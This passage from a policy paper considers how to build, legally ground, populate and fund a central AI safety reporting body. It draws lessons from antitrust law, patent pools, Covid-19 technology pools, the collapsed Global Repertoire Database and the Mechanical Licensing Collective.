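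A central AI body poses less antitrust risk to developers if the government runs it, because sending test results separately to a public office doesn't require developers to agree on anything with one another. If they pool the same results in an industry-run body, they may be telling rivals what they will release and when.

The debate over a waiver depends on how much of this existing law already allows. According to Just Security, company lawyers often won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other labs, even about security, because the law is too unclear. The International Center for Law & Economics gives the example of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which began using the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they had founded with Microsoft, to share information about attempts to copy their models' abilities. The companies remained unsure how much they could lawfully share. The lawyer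 Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

Most of the antitrust specialists whose answers appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). One warned that industries have a long history of passing off anticompetitive standards as safety measures. Another cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. That precedent suggests that a judge may refuse to weigh safety against lost competition at all, which is a problem for the labs.

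The waiver has little political support. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported one attempt to pass it, but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree. The Trump administration called the companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging", or trying to keep rivals out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also think the request is a ruse. That suspicion is reasonable when the request covers a joint slowdown, but much less so when it covers exchanging reports about a security flaw, which keeps no product off the market.

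### Statute, executive order or industry agreement

An industry agreement is the quickest way to start an AI body. It needs no legislative vote, and the labs already have the specialists. But it binds only those who join, and members can leave. It also invites the objection that Chin made to the Book Rights Registry, since the largest developers would set terms for smaller ones and for the public, who have no say in the agreement.

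Guidance would reduce the legal risk without removing it. The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) urged them to include safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue over a particular plan. Neither guidelines nor a letter would stop private plaintiffs from suing. If ten million subscribers paid $20 a month and a jury decided that a slowdown cost them 5 percent of a year's value, damages would be $12 each, or $120 million, which would be tripled to $360 million. Any one of the companies could have to pay the whole amount. An older law reduces triple damages to single damages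 for joint research ventures that notify the government, but it was never meant to protect agreements to hold back products.

An executive order is nearly as quick and can make reporting compulsory if an existing statute gives the president that power. President Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about industrial supplies, to make developers report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before courts settled whether the act allowed this. Developers can challenge such an order by arguing that the statute behind it was about something else. The Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 because no law authorized it, and since 2022 it has required clear authority from Congress for agency decisions of great economic importance. A purely voluntary review programme, like the Trump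 administration's present one, gives developers less to sue over, but the government can't enforce it if a developer withdraws.

A statute can compel every developer to take part, fund an office, shield approved cooperation from antitrust suits and stay in force when the president changes. But passing one is slow, and it can still fail in court, as the French law did. In the United States, developers could challenge compulsory public reports under the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated that amendment by making social media companies report how they moderated speech such as hate speech. Confidential filings of facts about a model should be easier to defend. A developer refused a licence could also claim that it had no fair hearing, much as critics of the EU's patent register complained about access to the courts.

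Vague wording can also weaken an agency's authority, because since 2024 US judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. If Congress doesn't specify which updates turn a model into a new one, developers can ask a judge to decide. The July version of the FRONTIER Act reduces this risk by leaving the criteria to the Under Secretary. Even a clear statute can grant too little authority. Under the federal testing gate that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, testers would not be able to block a release, and developers could go ahead if the testers missed a deadline.

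The three routes suit different jobs. Developers could begin sharing reports of security flaws under an industry agreement with a business review letter, since sharing works even if some developers stay out. An executive order could support a register for a while if the order's legal basis held. A power to refuse or stop releases needs a statute, because it has to bind even the developer that objects most.

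Congress also combined public authority with private management in the Music Modernization Act, which let the Copyright Office choose a nonprofit to run the new licensing system and included limited antitrust exemptions. An AI statute could likewise authorize an industry body to relay incident reports and list what its members may discuss under an antitrust exemption. The list would have to exclude release dates and prices, or the exemption would cover the conduct that the subscribers are suing over.

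## Getting the holders of the information to take part

Even with a sound legal basis, an AI body would depend on developers for most of its information. Developers can refuse to join a voluntary scheme, and under a compulsory one they can file late or reveal as little as the law allows. Patent pools offer useful evidence on this behaviour because economists have worked out when a patent owner gains by refusing to join and have counted how many refuse.

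### Why staying out can pay

Suppose five companies each own one patent that every maker of a certain device needs. The makers would sell 100,000 devices a year if the patents were free, and every dollar of royalty per device reduces sales by 1,000. An owner that sets its own price ignores the sales the other four lose when it charges more. Each charges $16.67, so the makers pay $83.33 per device and sell about 16,700, and each owner earns about $278,000. A pool of all five would charge $50 in total, sales would rise to 50,000, and each owner would earn $500,000.

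Economists call this problem royalty stacking. *Public Policy toward Patent Pools* (Lerner and Tirole, 2008) compares the separate owners to tax collectors along a river who each tax the same barge. Some owners stay out of the pool even though it leaves both owners and device makers better off.

But if one owner stays outside the pool, the other four and the outsider act as two sellers, each charging $33.33. The outsider keeps $1.11 million, while the four members split the same amount. The table continues the example until the pool is gone.

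| Owners in the pool | Total royalty per device | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $50.00 | $500,000 | – |
| 4 | $66.67 | $278,000 | $1,111,000 |
| 3 | $75.00 | $208,000 | $625,000 |
| 2 | $80.00 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| None | $83.33 | – | $278,000 |

At every pool size, a member would earn more by leaving, provided the others stayed. This holdout problem disappears when there are only two owners, since each would earn $1.25 million in the pool and $1.11 million outside it, but five owners are already too many in this example. *Patent Pool Outsiders* (Mattioli 2018) describes a 2005 model by Reiko Aoki and Sadao Nagaoka with a similar result, in which a complete pool can form only if few companies hold essential patents.

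An owner has a reason to stay in the pool if it expects that leaving would break the pool up, because it would then get $278,000 instead of $500,000. Organisers can use this by refusing to open until everyone has signed. But the last owner to sign can then demand extra, and a backer can still pull out before the opening, as some collecting societies did with the Global Repertoire Database.

Organisers can't easily lock members in either. Competition authorities in the United States and Europe want members to remain free to license their patents separately, in case the pool is a cartel. Lerner and Tirole (2003) showed in *Efficient Patent Pools* why this freedom is a useful test for one. Suppose two patents do nearly the same job, so a manufacturer that has one would pay only $3 more for the other. Competing owners could then charge at most $3 each, or $6 together. A pool might charge $10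 and pay each owner $5. If separate licences are allowed, one owner can offer its patent alone for just under $7. The manufacturer saves more than $3 by giving up a second patent worth $3 to it, and the owner gets more than its $5 share. The pool therefore can't keep its price above $6.

When manufacturers need both patents, a licence for one alone is useless, and the pool's lower price holds. Authorities can therefore require separate licensing without knowing which kind of pool they face. In their later article, Lerner and Tirole add exceptions, for example when some manufacturers want only one patent. The rule is still a good one, but it means pools stay voluntary.

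A developer that stays out of a voluntary exchange of AI incident reports saves staff time and avoids the embarrassment of reporting, and it still benefits if other developers' reports lead to safer models and calmer customers. Unlike a patent holder, it earns no royalties by staying out, but it too does best when everyone else takes part.

### Who joins

Researchers usually can't tell what share of eligible owners joined a patent pool, because nobody has a list of who was eligible. *To join or not to join* (Layne-Farrar and Lerner, 2011) avoids this problem by covering pools built on technical standards. Companies that help write a standard usually declare which of their patents they think it requires, so the declarations can serve as the list. According to Mattioli, the most complete pool in the study held 89 percent of the relevant patents and the least complete held 10 percent. Most pools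 had attracted about a third of the eligible firms.

These figures probably understate participation somewhat, because companies can declare any patents they like, while pools hire independent experts who reject patents the standard doesn't need. But wrong declarations would not explain which firms stayed out. Firms that made products using the standard were more likely to join, as were firms with many patents in it. Owners of especially valuable patents tended to avoid pools that divided the money according to how many patents each member held. The study could include only pools that had formed, because owners who never managed to agree left no membership list.

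Both kinds of firm held patents on MPEG-2, the video standard behind DVDs and digital television. Thomson, a French electronics company, at first licensed its patents alone. It also made set-top boxes, for which it needed the other owners' patents, and it joined the MPEG-2 patent pool in 2002. Lucent, an American telecoms company, had a large licensing department and thought that two of its patents were worth more than the pool would pay. It helped plan the pool but told the others on launch day in 1997 that it would not join.

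Lucent's decision to stay out of the MPEG-2 patent pool turned out badly. Device makers knew the pool's published rate and wouldn't pay Lucent much more. In 2006 Lucent was about to merge with Alcatel, a pool member whose contract also covered its affiliates' patents, so Lucent moved its MPEG-2 patents into a trust to keep them out of the pool. It lost a patent suit against Microsoft, and in 2007 the pool's administrator, MPEG LA, sued over the trust. After a settlement in 2010 the patents ended up in the pool, but Lucent could not recover the royalties it had missed.

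Mattioli concludes that economists have overrated the power of patent owners who stay outside a pool. One head of licensing told him that an outsider might get 30 or 40 percent more than the pool's rate, but not 300 percent more. In the five-owner example, the outsider charges $33.33 for a patent that would have cost $10 in a complete pool. The example probably exaggerates the gain, because no device maker objects by pointing to the pool's price. But Mattioli's evidence comes mainly from interviews about two pools that succeeded, and people who run pools have some interest in saying that outsiders do badly.

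He also argues that bringing in the last owner can cost more than leaving it out. Suppose nine pool members each receive $1 per device and an outsider charges $2, so a manufacturer pays $11 per device. If the outsider will join only for $2, and the pool pays every owner the same, the manufacturer pays $20. An AI body that offers a reluctant developer lighter reporting would face a similar problem if the other developers demanded the same terms.

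### Two pools for one video standard

Owners who dislike a pool's terms can also set up a second pool, as happened with HEVC, a newer standard for compressing high-resolution video. MPEG LA had gathered patents from 27 owners when a rival pool, HEVC Advance, appeared in 2015, naming General Electric, Technicolor, Dolby, Philips and Mitsubishi Electric as members. Manufacturers then had to deal with two pools, and analysts warned that the extra cost and uncertainty could hold back 4K streaming.

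Some of the companies that would have had to pay looked for a way to avoid it. Later in 2015, Google, Microsoft, Netflix and others formed an alliance to develop AV1, a competing format they planned to offer royalty-free. By December 2025, AV1 was gaining ground with major streaming platforms and chipmakers (Ritti, 2025, *Combined Access Advance, Via LA codec pools could fend off AV1 threat*).

That month Access Advance (2025), which runs the HEVC Advance pool, announced that it was taking over the rival programme, which Via Licensing Alliance had run since absorbing MPEG LA in 2023. The pool now operates as VCL Advance, and Access Advance's *VCL Advance Patent Pool* presents the takeover as an answer to years of calls for a unified approach. It took ten years to bring both pools under one administrator, even though the patent owners Dolby, Philips and Mitsubishi held stakes in both administrators,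 according to ip fray's *Access Advance acquires Via Licensing Alliance’s HEVC, VVC patent pools*.

Rival industry bodies for AI safety could leave officials with a similar gap. If two developers reported to one body and three to another, an attack on all five might look like two smaller attacks unless the bodies compared their files. Each body would also be tempted to recruit members by asking them for less information.

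### Two pools for one emergency

Covid-19 offers a closer test of what makes companies share, because two pools sought patents and technical knowledge for the same disease. The World Health Organization (WHO) opened the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool (C-TAP) in May 2020, after Costa Rica proposed it. Developers of vaccines, treatments and tests were to share their patents, data and manufacturing methods, which C-TAP would pass to qualified manufacturers.

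By November 2022 C-TAP had received 12 technologies, one from Spain's national research council and 11 from the US National Institutes of Health. *Make pooling work to end pandemics* (Hochberger, 2022) found that no private drug company had contributed. C-TAP ended with six licences covering 15 technologies.

The Medicines Patent Pool, founded in 2010 to widen access to HIV drugs, did far better. Companies signed at least 90 licence agreements for Covid treatments, about two-thirds of them through this pool. Merck, Pfizer and Shionogi all let it license their antiviral pills to generic manufacturers. The three licences together covered 119 low- and middle-income countries, with 56 percent of the world's population.

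Hochberger interviewed 21 people, including WHO staff, funders, campaigners and drug company representatives, about what went wrong at C-TAP. They all blamed a lack of money, staff and political support. Three WHO employees worked on it part-time, alongside about ten outside consultants. Its funding came to roughly $3.5 million, part of it spread over five years. Over a five-year period, that would pay for four or five specialists at $150,000 a year each. C-TAP had no plan for approaching companies, and donors hesitated to give more because it had produced so few results.

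More money would have helped C-TAP, but a lack of money can't be the whole explanation. The Medicines Patent Pool negotiated and signed C-TAP's licences as well as its own, so companies dealt with the same experienced negotiators either way.

Speed is a similarly weak explanation, because C-TAP signed its first licence in late 2021, around the time that Merck and Pfizer signed with the Medicines Patent Pool. C-TAP did lose some vaccines by being slow. Its staff hesitated over products that regulators had not yet approved, and one vaccine developer lost interest after winning approval. The Medicines Patent Pool had signed up the three pills before regulators authorised them. A company with an unproven product has more reason to share it than a company with a successful one.

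Industry representatives said that companies were already transferring technology themselves and that C-TAP added nothing. In an interview by Ravelo (2022), *WHO's Dr. Mariângela Simão on COVID-19 regrets and unfinished business*, Simão, the WHO official in charge of C-TAP, said that companies prefer bilateral deals, where they can set the terms, and that big drug companies and collaborative schemes did not trust each other. But Pfizer trusted one scheme enough to join it, so general distrust of pools doesn't explain much.

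The territory the licences covered probably mattered more. C-TAP aimed for worldwide licences, and its first ones charged no royalties in poorer countries. Pfizer's licence through the Medicines Patent Pool covered 95 countries and left the rich markets to Pfizer. It charged no royalties during the emergency, but allowed them afterwards in most of the 95 countries. According to Hochberger, C-TAP was willing to negotiate on royalties and territory, but said so mainly in private talks. Companies that had already ruled it out may never have learned this.

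The comparison has a serious flaw, though, because the Medicines Patent Pool was licensing pills, which a good generic manufacturer can often copy with little help. C-TAP hoped for vaccines, whose makers would have had to teach other factories how to produce them. Companies might have refused to share vaccines on any terms.

Government pressure worked where governments tried it. Spain and the United States persuaded their own public laboratories to contribute to C-TAP. Rich countries paid for much of the research behind the vaccines and bought the doses, but they did not make sharing through C-TAP a condition. An AstraZeneca director told Hochberger that such a condition from the European Commission would have had influence.

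Participation also did less good than one would expect from the number of agreements. A generic version of Pfizer's pill passed WHO's quality checks within a year of the original's approval, compared with three to four years at best for HIV drugs. But by then most of the demand had gone, because vaccines had been available for more than a year. WHO has since replaced C-TAP with a Health Technology Access Programme, which chooses priority technologies and looks for partners to develop and make them. WHO lists a rapid test from SD Biosensor, a private South Korean company, among the technologies it now passes to manufacturers.

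Drug companies shared information most readily where they had the least to lose. A voluntary AI body should likewise expect developers to be more open about last year's model than about the one they plan to release next month.

### Copyright licences that few developers want

In the market for AI training data, the owners of books, songs and articles have organised, but AI developers are holding back. Several CMOs now offer collective copyright licences for training. Wolters Kluwer's 2026 blog post *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* describes three. The Swedish music society STIM launched one in September 2025, the Copyright Clearance Center offers one in the United States, and Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency, which had earlier given up on extended licensing, has announced another.

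In early 2025 Poland, then holding the presidency of the EU Council, asked governments and collective management organizations (CMOs) about the market for AI licences. The Council of the European Union's *Policy questionnaire on the Challenges facing Collective Management Organizations* (2025) summarises answers from 24 member states and reports that such licensing "remains rare in the EU". Most CMOs said they were willing to license but developers did not want to negotiate. The CMOs have an interest in saying this because they sell the licences, but the reasons they give are plausible.

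EU law lets developers copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has opted out, so many of them see no need to pay. Others deny using the works, or refuse to disclose their training data by calling it a trade secret. A collective management organisation (CMO) cannot easily sue over copying that it can't prove. Some developers have already finished training on the works, which leaves little to sell them.

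Some of the difficulty comes from the owners. Smaller CMOs said their members had not authorised them to license AI training, and music producers often prefer to negotiate for themselves. Large owners can do that, and the blog post cites a count of more than 79 individual deals worldwide between March 2023 and February 2025. A developer that has licensed the biggest catalogues directly has less reason to buy a collective licence that covers mostly smaller creators, and only those who have signed up.

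In March 2026 the European Parliament called on the Commission to help CMOs and developers reach voluntary agreements. It also wanted the law to presume that a developer had infringed copyright if it failed to disclose its training data, unless it could prove otherwise. The presumption would probably do more than the Commission's help to bring developers into agreements, because a developer that kept its data secret would bear the risk that now falls on the copyright owner. An AI regulator could similarly treat a missing safety test as a failed one.

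### Levers for an AI body

Legislators can also order developers to take part. A duty to file worked poorly for the US clinical trials database, where officials didn't collect the fines. The MPEG-2 pool enforced a duty written into a contract, but it needed more than two years of litigation against a company that had joined through a merger to bring in the Lucent patents. A frontier model may be out of date before such a long case ends, so an AI body would need penalties that apply while a dispute continues.

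Access to something valuable can also bring in a firm that would otherwise stay out. Thomson joined the MPEG-2 pool partly because it needed a licence. Some pools require anyone who takes a licence to offer their own essential patents in return, and the US Justice Department accepted a version of this rule for 3G phone patents. An AI body could share warnings about cyberattacks and attempts to steal models only with developers that send in their own. This would cost little, but would work badly for warnings that everyone needs to receive for the public's sake.

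A government can make market access the reward for taking part, as Hadfield proposes to do through checks by buyers. This is a strong incentive if legislators can pass it, but the EU patent regulation, which relied on a similar threat, never became law.

Conditions on public money raise fewer objections because nobody has to accept the money. The Covid vaccine contracts show that governments must set their conditions before they sign. An agency that buys AI services could write into the contract that the supplier must register its models and report incidents, whereas the Trump administration's voluntary reviews rely on goodwill. This gives the government less influence when it is a small customer. If government contracts bring in 2 percent of a developer's revenue, the developer can turn down a contract with a condition that would delay its main product.

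Legal protection removes a reason to refuse to take part. Organisers formed almost no new patent pools in the United States for decades after the Second World War because they feared antitrust suits. In April 1997 the MPEG-2 group asked the Justice Department for assurance about its plan. The department replied in June that it had no significant objection, and other pools followed. Lucent stayed out of the MPEG-2 pool even though it had signed the letter asking for that assurance.

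Developers may also worry about how the information they hand over will be used. Hochberger suggests that drug companies feared exposing research that also lay behind products they did not want to share. An AI developer's test results could likewise help a rival or a plaintiff. A statute could limit who may read a report and bar its use in court. It should still allow lawsuits over the events the report describes, or a developer could escape liability for an accident by reporting it first.

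## Agreeing who controls the body and who pays for it

Organisations can agree to share their records and still disagree about who should pay to maintain them. The music industry's Global Repertoire Database (GRD) had the support of the biggest publishers, Apple, Google and most of the leading collecting societies (CMOs). It had a design, a firm of consultants and plans for a head office in London. Its backers abandoned it in July 2014 because the societies would not keep funding it.

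### Six years of planning

In September 2008 Neelie Kroes, then the EU's competition commissioner, began a series of roundtables on the obstacles to selling music online. Each country's society held records of its own members' songs, and nobody had a complete set. According to WIPO's *Global Repertoire Database* (2011), a set of slides on the project, the participants agreed that the industry needed one accurate record of who owned each song and who could license it. They set up a working group to look into it.

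By 2011 the group included the publishers EMI and Universal, the societies PRS for Music (Britain), SACEM (France) and STIM (Sweden), and the digital music companies iTunes (Apple), Google and Omnifone. International associations of publishers, societies and songwriters also had seats. After inviting bids, the group had chosen ICE to supply the technology and the consultants Deloitte to manage the project. Music Business Journal's *Waiting for GRD* (2012) noted that PRS and STIM owned ICE outright, so two members of the group would supply the system that all the other societies were to rely on.

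Deloitte consulted more than 450 people at over 80 organisations. According to Milosic's *The Failure Of The Global Repertoire Database*, the resulting estimates were that the database would cost €23–32 million to set up and €6.4–11.6 million a year to run, and would save the industry 0.7–1 percent of global royalty revenue each year. Music Business Journal put global music publishing revenue at about $8 billion, which would make the saving $56–80 million a year. At $1.30 to the euro, set-up and the first year of operation would have cost $38–57 million in total. On its backers' cost and savings estimates, the database would therefore have paid for itself within about a year of opening.

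Much of the saving from the Global Repertoire Database would have come from ending duplicate work. Publishers were registering the same song with several societies, and each society kept and corrected its own copy of the record. Collecting royalties cost the industry about $800 million a year. But much of that money paid for the societies' own offices, and the societies were also supposed to cover most of the set-up costs, in proportion to their size. Thirteen of them were to provide the money as a kind of loan (Cusic, 2013, *Global Repertoire Database At Midem; 'This Year It Is Real'*).

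The project raised its money one phase at a time. According to the slides, one aim of Deloitte's first phase was to secure funding for the next. This let the societies start without committing to the full cost, but it also gave them a chance to leave at every stage.

At a trade fair in early 2012, Google's head of music licensing, Sami Valkonen, warned that the Global Repertoire Database might stall if Deloitte's report came late. A year later he told the same fair that the project had gone from a PowerPoint to something real. The backers had aimed to open in the second quarter of 2014, but in May 2013 PRS moved the first release to 2015 (Music Industry Newsletter, *Global Repertoire Database 'first release' now scheduled for 2015*, 2013). That month Boris Johnson, then the mayor of London, welcomed the news that the headquarters would open there later in the year (Mayor of London, *Mayor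 welcomes headquarters plan for international music organisation*, 2013). The operations centre would be in Berlin.

By early 2014 the Global Repertoire Database project was missing its own deadlines, according to *PRS confirms Global Repertoire Database “cannot” move forward* (Cooke, 2014). On 20 June the International Confederation of Music Publishers (ICMP) said rumours of the project's death were premature, but on 10 July PRS confirmed it was over. *PRS disappointed at Global Repertoire Database collapse* (Music Ally, 2014) lists ASCAP, Canada's SOCAN, SACEM, Italy's SIAE, Spain's SGAE and PRS among the societies that had withdrawn future funding.

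Each withdrawal raised the cost for the societies that stayed. If thirteen societies had split €32 million equally, each would have owed about €2.5 million. With six gone, the remaining seven would have owed about €4.6 million each. The real increase would have been larger, because shares depended on size and several of the biggest societies had left.

### One loss in two currencies

Reports of the failure's cost seem to disagree. Music Week, citing unnamed sources, reported that the backers had spent about £8 million of publishers' and songwriters' money and would probably never get it back. Milosic refers to a debt of more than $13.7 million, and Music Business Journal's *A Pan European Licensing Initiative* (2015) to debts of $14 million.

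The £8 million and $14 million figures are almost certainly the same money, since the pound was worth about $1.71 in early July 2014, which makes £8 million about $13.7 million. Adding the spending to the debt would count it twice. The societies' loans would explain how the same sum could be both spent and owed. It came to about €10 million, less than half of Deloitte's lowest estimate for setting up the database.

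### Why the societies stopped paying

The funding dispute is the only explanation with a named source. In a statement on 20 June, the ICMP (2014) said that various collecting societies had failed to agree on funding, and Music Week's unnamed sources said the same. PRS expressed disappointment but gave no reason. The ICMP speaks for publishers, who had their own grievances against the societies, so it was hardly neutral. Even if its account is right, it doesn't explain why the societies failed to agree, when thirteen societies had been prepared to lend the money a year earlier and the sums were small compared with what they spent on collection.

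One theory is that the societies feared the database would make them redundant. Cooke (2014) explains it more fully in *As the GRD runs aground, what next?*. Big publishers were starting to license streaming services directly, but they still needed the societies to divide the money, because only the societies knew who owned which share of a song. With a complete global database, a streaming service could work out the shares and pay the owners itself. Cooke concludes that making the societies the main funders was perhaps unwise, but he attributes the theory to what "cynics" might say, and Milosic attributes a similar one to "some sources". No society has said it on the record. The societies also knew from the start what the database would do, and they backed it for years. But direct licensing was growing during that time, so the threat may have looked worse in 2014 than in 2010.

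Milosic also suggests there was a fight over who would control the data, but names no source. Two years before the collapse, Music Business Journal had speculated that publishers in a small country such as Slovakia might distrust a central register dominated by big publishers. *Music 2025* (Lyons, Sun and colleagues, 2019), a study for Britain's Intellectual Property Office, offers some background support. One of the more than 50 people in the industry interviewed for it said that "technology is not the problem, people are", though the remark was about music data in general. The claim that ASCAP was the first to leave is weaker still, since both accounts that make it qualify it with "allegedly".

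Rival databases probably explain more than any of these. The ICMP's June statement asked societies to reconsider spending publishers' and songwriters' income on several costly databases that would each be incomplete. Cooke described regional joint ventures with their own databases as "mini-GRDs". Two European groups resulted, according to Lyons and colleagues. PRS and STIM now ran ICE with Germany's GEMA, while Armonia brought together SACEM, SGAE and SIAE. Four of the six societies on Music Ally's list therefore ended up in one of these groups.

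A collecting society with a regional database kept its role and its control over the data, and did not want to pay for a second system. This explanation is compatible with the others. But the order of events doesn't prove it, because societies that already expected the Global Repertoire Database (GRD) to fail would also have built alternatives.

The European Commission had helped to create the rivalry. It had objected on competition grounds to an earlier agreement that would have let one society license online music for the others. In 2005 it recommended that owners be free to withdraw their online rights from their national society. The societies then had to compete for the big publishers' catalogues, and good ownership records were one thing they could offer. In 2008 Kroes brought these competitors together to discuss a shared record.

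Rivals can share a database without a law requiring it, if the arrangement is small enough. ASCAP and BMI run Songview, which shows who controls the public performance rights in songs, and the other two US performing rights organisations, SESAC and GMR, have now agreed to add their data (U.S. Copyright Office's *Letter on Issues Related to Performing Rights Organizations*). Songview needs agreement from only four organisations in one country, and each still licenses its own songs.

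### Two earlier attempts

ASCAP and PRS had tried something similar in 2000, when they and the Dutch society Buma/Stemra, later with SOCAN, formed the International Music Joint Venture to run a shared copyright database. Hits Daily Double's *New European Online Rights Firm Wanted* (2000) reported that the venture ordered a system from the software company Atos Origin for €8.1 million, for delivery in April 2002. The venture failed even though the price was only about half a percent of the €1.6 billion in royalties that the system was to handle.

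In 2011 WIPO launched a project to build an International Music Registry, which would have linked existing databases and left their owners in charge of them. Music Business Journal's *IMR's Scoping Report* (2012) describes the plan as a "registry of registries" covering recordings and performances as well as songs. WIPO was willing to pay for it and recover only its costs, according to All About Jazz's *Jim Griffin, WIPO Spearheading an International Music Registry*. But parts of the music industry, especially in rich countries, were hostile to any direct involvement by WIPO, and its offer of money and neutral management did not overcome their distrust. The registry never opened. By contrast, the GRD's backers trusted their own project enough to design it, but then disagreed about who would pay.

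### Making the customers pay

The US Congress settled the question of payment in the Music Modernization Act of 2018, which created a blanket copyright licence for the "mechanical" right. This right covers copying a song, and US law also applies it to streaming. A service with the blanket licence reports what people played and sends the royalties to the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), which finds the owners and pays them.

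The services also pay the MLC's reasonable running costs on top of the royalties, through a charge called the administrative assessment (U.S. Copyright Office (2026)). A second nonprofit, the Digital Licensee Coordinator, bargains over the amount for the services, and if the two sides can't agree, a panel called the Copyright Royalty Judges decides. The services had good reason to accept this arrangement, because before the act they needed a copyright licence for each song, and songwriters they had missed were suing them.

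Copyright owners run the MLC. The act requires it to be a nonprofit created by copyright owners (The MLC (2026)), and gives publishers ten of the fourteen voting seats on its board and songwriters the other four. The services have one non-voting seat. The GRD's arrangement was almost the reverse, since Apple, Google and Omnifone sat on its working group while the societies were to provide most of the money.

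This arrangement lets the MLC act against the companies that fund it. In May 2024 it sued Spotify, which had added audiobooks to its Premium subscriptions and then reclassified the subscriptions as "bundles", a category with lower royalties. A court dismissed the claims in January 2025 but later let the MLC file an amended complaint. The assessment covers legal costs, so Spotify is helping to pay for the case against it. The publishers on the board don't pay the assessment, so they have little reason to keep the budget down. The services do, and the judges decide between them.

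The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, chose the MLC in July 2019 and must review that choice every five years. The first review began in January 2024 and drew more than 60 comments, most of them favourable. In June 2026 the Register kept the MLC in place and called the system "a great success" for publishers, songwriters and services. Music Business Worldwide's *US Register of Copyrights continues The MLC's designation* (2026) reports that she also recommended better database tools, more openness about how the MLC invests the money it holds, and fuller disclosure of match rates, the share of royalties it can link to an identified owner. The review took 29 months, nearly half of the five-year cycle. The next is due to start in January 2029.

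By June 2026 the services had paid a quarter of a billion dollars to set up and run the MLC, according to *U.S. Copyright Office's Redesignation of the MLC and DLC* (2026), a statement from their trade association, DIMA. The MLC had paid out nearly $4 billion. The cost was 6.4 cents for each dollar paid to owners if the payout was $3.9 billion, or about 7 cents if it was just over $3.5 billion, DIMA's own figure.

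The ratio includes the cost of building the system, which the MLC won't have to pay again, so it should be lower in later years. It leaves out what publishers spend on registering songs and correcting records, what the services spend on reporting, and what the Copyright Office spends on supervision. It also depends on the royalty rate. If the rate doubled, the cost per dollar would fall by nearly half even if the MLC were no more efficient. The ratio doesn't measure whether the money went to the right people.

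Lyons and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Will Page and David Safir that puts the headline cost of administering songwriters' royalties from a stream at 14 percent in Europe. That figure covers more rights in many more countries, so it isn't directly comparable with the MLC's 6 or 7 cents. The MLC credits "powerful legislation" first, ahead of regulators, the industry's involvement and its own staff (The MLC's *MLC Initial Submission* (2024)). It has an interest in praising the law that created it, but the comparison with the GRD supports it on one point, because any society could leave the GRD, while a streaming service can't keep the blanket licence if it stops paying its share of the costs.

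### Three ways to pay for an AI body

An AI body that relied on voluntary contributions from developers would share the GRD's weakness. A developer could stop paying after an unfavourable test result, and the others would have to cover its share or cut the budget. Founders could reduce this risk by collecting several years' money before anyone knew what the body would find. They should also avoid buying the body's testing software from one of the developers, or that developer could gain the position PRS and STIM held through ICE.

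A government has three main ways to fund the body: fees for each review, a levy on the industry, or general taxation. Each carries a risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees.

If each developer submits four models or major updates a year, a fee of $5 million per review covers the cost. But if two developers pause for a year, income falls by 40 percent, to $60 million. The office would have to lay off staff because firms were being cautious, and its managers would have reason to hope for more releases. Fees also give a firm power over the office if the firm can switch to another regulator. The US Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from the lenders it supervised. In 2007 Countrywide, a giant mortgage lender, switched to it from another regulator. Countrywide was in deep trouble within a year, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the office.

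With a levy, the government sets the budget first and then divides it among the firms, as happens with the MLC's costs. A pause by two developers would not reduce the body's funding if they still paid. Equal shares of $20 million would be negligible for the largest developers but a burden on one that only just met the July version of the FRONTIER Act's spending test. That test is $1 billion over three years, or about $333 million a year, and the levy would equal 6 percent of that. If the shares followed revenue and one developer had 60 percent of the industry's revenue, it would pay $60 million, and its complaints about waste would carry a lot of weight in Congress. Extending the levy to cloud companies and large business customers would dilute its influence but create more opponents of the bill.

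Rules like the MLC's might offer some protection. Developers could challenge the total before independent judges, as the services can, but they would have to keep paying in the meantime and would have no vote on how the office treats their models. The MLC's board would be harder to copy. Publishers and songwriters watch the MLC closely because it handles their money, but the people a dangerous model might harm don't know they are at risk and have no association, so officials would have to represent them. State attorneys general are one possibility, since the July bill would already let them receive audit reports.

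Funding the office from general taxation would avoid any payment from the firms. A budget of $100 million would cost each US resident about 30 cents a year. Developers could still influence the budget through Congress, which has to approve it every year. Opponents could weaken the office without repealing the law that created it, by keeping its budget as small as that of WHO's Covid technology pool.

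The Copyright Office's fees for registering works depend less on an annual vote. The office calculates its costs and sends a proposed schedule to Congress, which then has 120 days to pass a law disapproving it (U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Fee Study* (2026)). If Congress does nothing, the office can bring in the new fees, whereas an agency that depends on annual funding would lose it. But the process is slow. The office began studying its costs in 2023 and sent its proposal, for its first fee change since 2020, in July 2026. The cost of testing a frontier model could change several times over in three years.

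A mix of taxes and an industry levy would probably suit an AI body best. Taxes could pay for the register and for receiving incident reports, which need a small, steady staff and should continue during a dispute with the industry. The levy could pay for testing models, which costs more and grows with the developers' work. Congress could let the levy rise by a fixed formula between reviews. Otherwise the body would have to ask for more money just when developers were complaining about its decisions.

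An AI body could not wait as long as the MLC did for its first review. The Register chose the MLC in July 2019 and did not decide to keep it until almost seven years later. The AI body would need an outside check on its spending and independence within its first two years, while Congress could still change how it is funded.

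## Deciding what counts as one entry and keeping the records correct

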